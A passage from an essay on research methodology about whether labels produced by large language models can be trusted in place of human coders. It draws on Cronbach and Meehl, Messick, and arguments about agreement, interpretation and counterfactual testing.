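The reply has a long history. Cronbach and Meehl imagine checking a test of "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist has rated an easy-going patient as rigid and, when asked why, mentions that the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Cronbach and Meehl conclude that the psychiatrist's rating may be no better than the test, and that there is no special reason to treat it as the standard. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few psychologists followed their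 advice, so the validity of many popular measures is still unknown.

Labels that researchers treat as human may have been produced with LLMs. Hansen cites a 2023 estimate that 33 to 46 per cent of crowd workers used LLMs for their tasks. If a model's labels match those workers' labels, the match may partly reflect agreement with another model.

But this history is a reason to test coders more, not to test models less. Messick wanted evidence of how people reach their answers too, for instance from asking them to think aloud as they work or from recording their eye movements. Cronbach and Meehl also give a reason not to treat agreement with people as the final standard for coders or models. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot to the touch. The readings then proved more consistent than touch and fitted better with other physical laws, and today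 nobody would correct a thermometer's reading by touch. A model could in principle come to measure a concept better than its coders do, and each improvement would at first look like disagreement with them.

Desai and colleagues argue that agreement doesn't capture a difference in how people and models interpret vague definitions. Coders can rely on shared training and on meetings with the researcher, who can trace the coders' interpretation to a discipline or a group of people. A model's interpretation comes from an unknown mixture of texts. This is a good argument against vague definitions, but it is weaker when the codebook is detailed, because the coders and the model then have the same written rules to follow.

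Whether it matters how the model reaches its labels therefore depends on what the researcher wants to do with them. If she only wants a count in the archive she sampled, equal agreement with careful reference labels justifies equal trust in the model. How the model reaches its labels matters when a shortcut would do harm, or when she suspects that her coders make the same mistakes. Even then, Messick does not require evidence of process. He holds that validity requires no single form of evidence, provided that the other forms make a convincing case.

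The researcher can also investigate how the model reaches its labels more easily than how a human coder does. She can give the model 5,000 reports overnight, each with one detail changed, and it will classify each one independently. A coder would recognize the second version of a report on the same march, and would probably guess by the third what she was testing.
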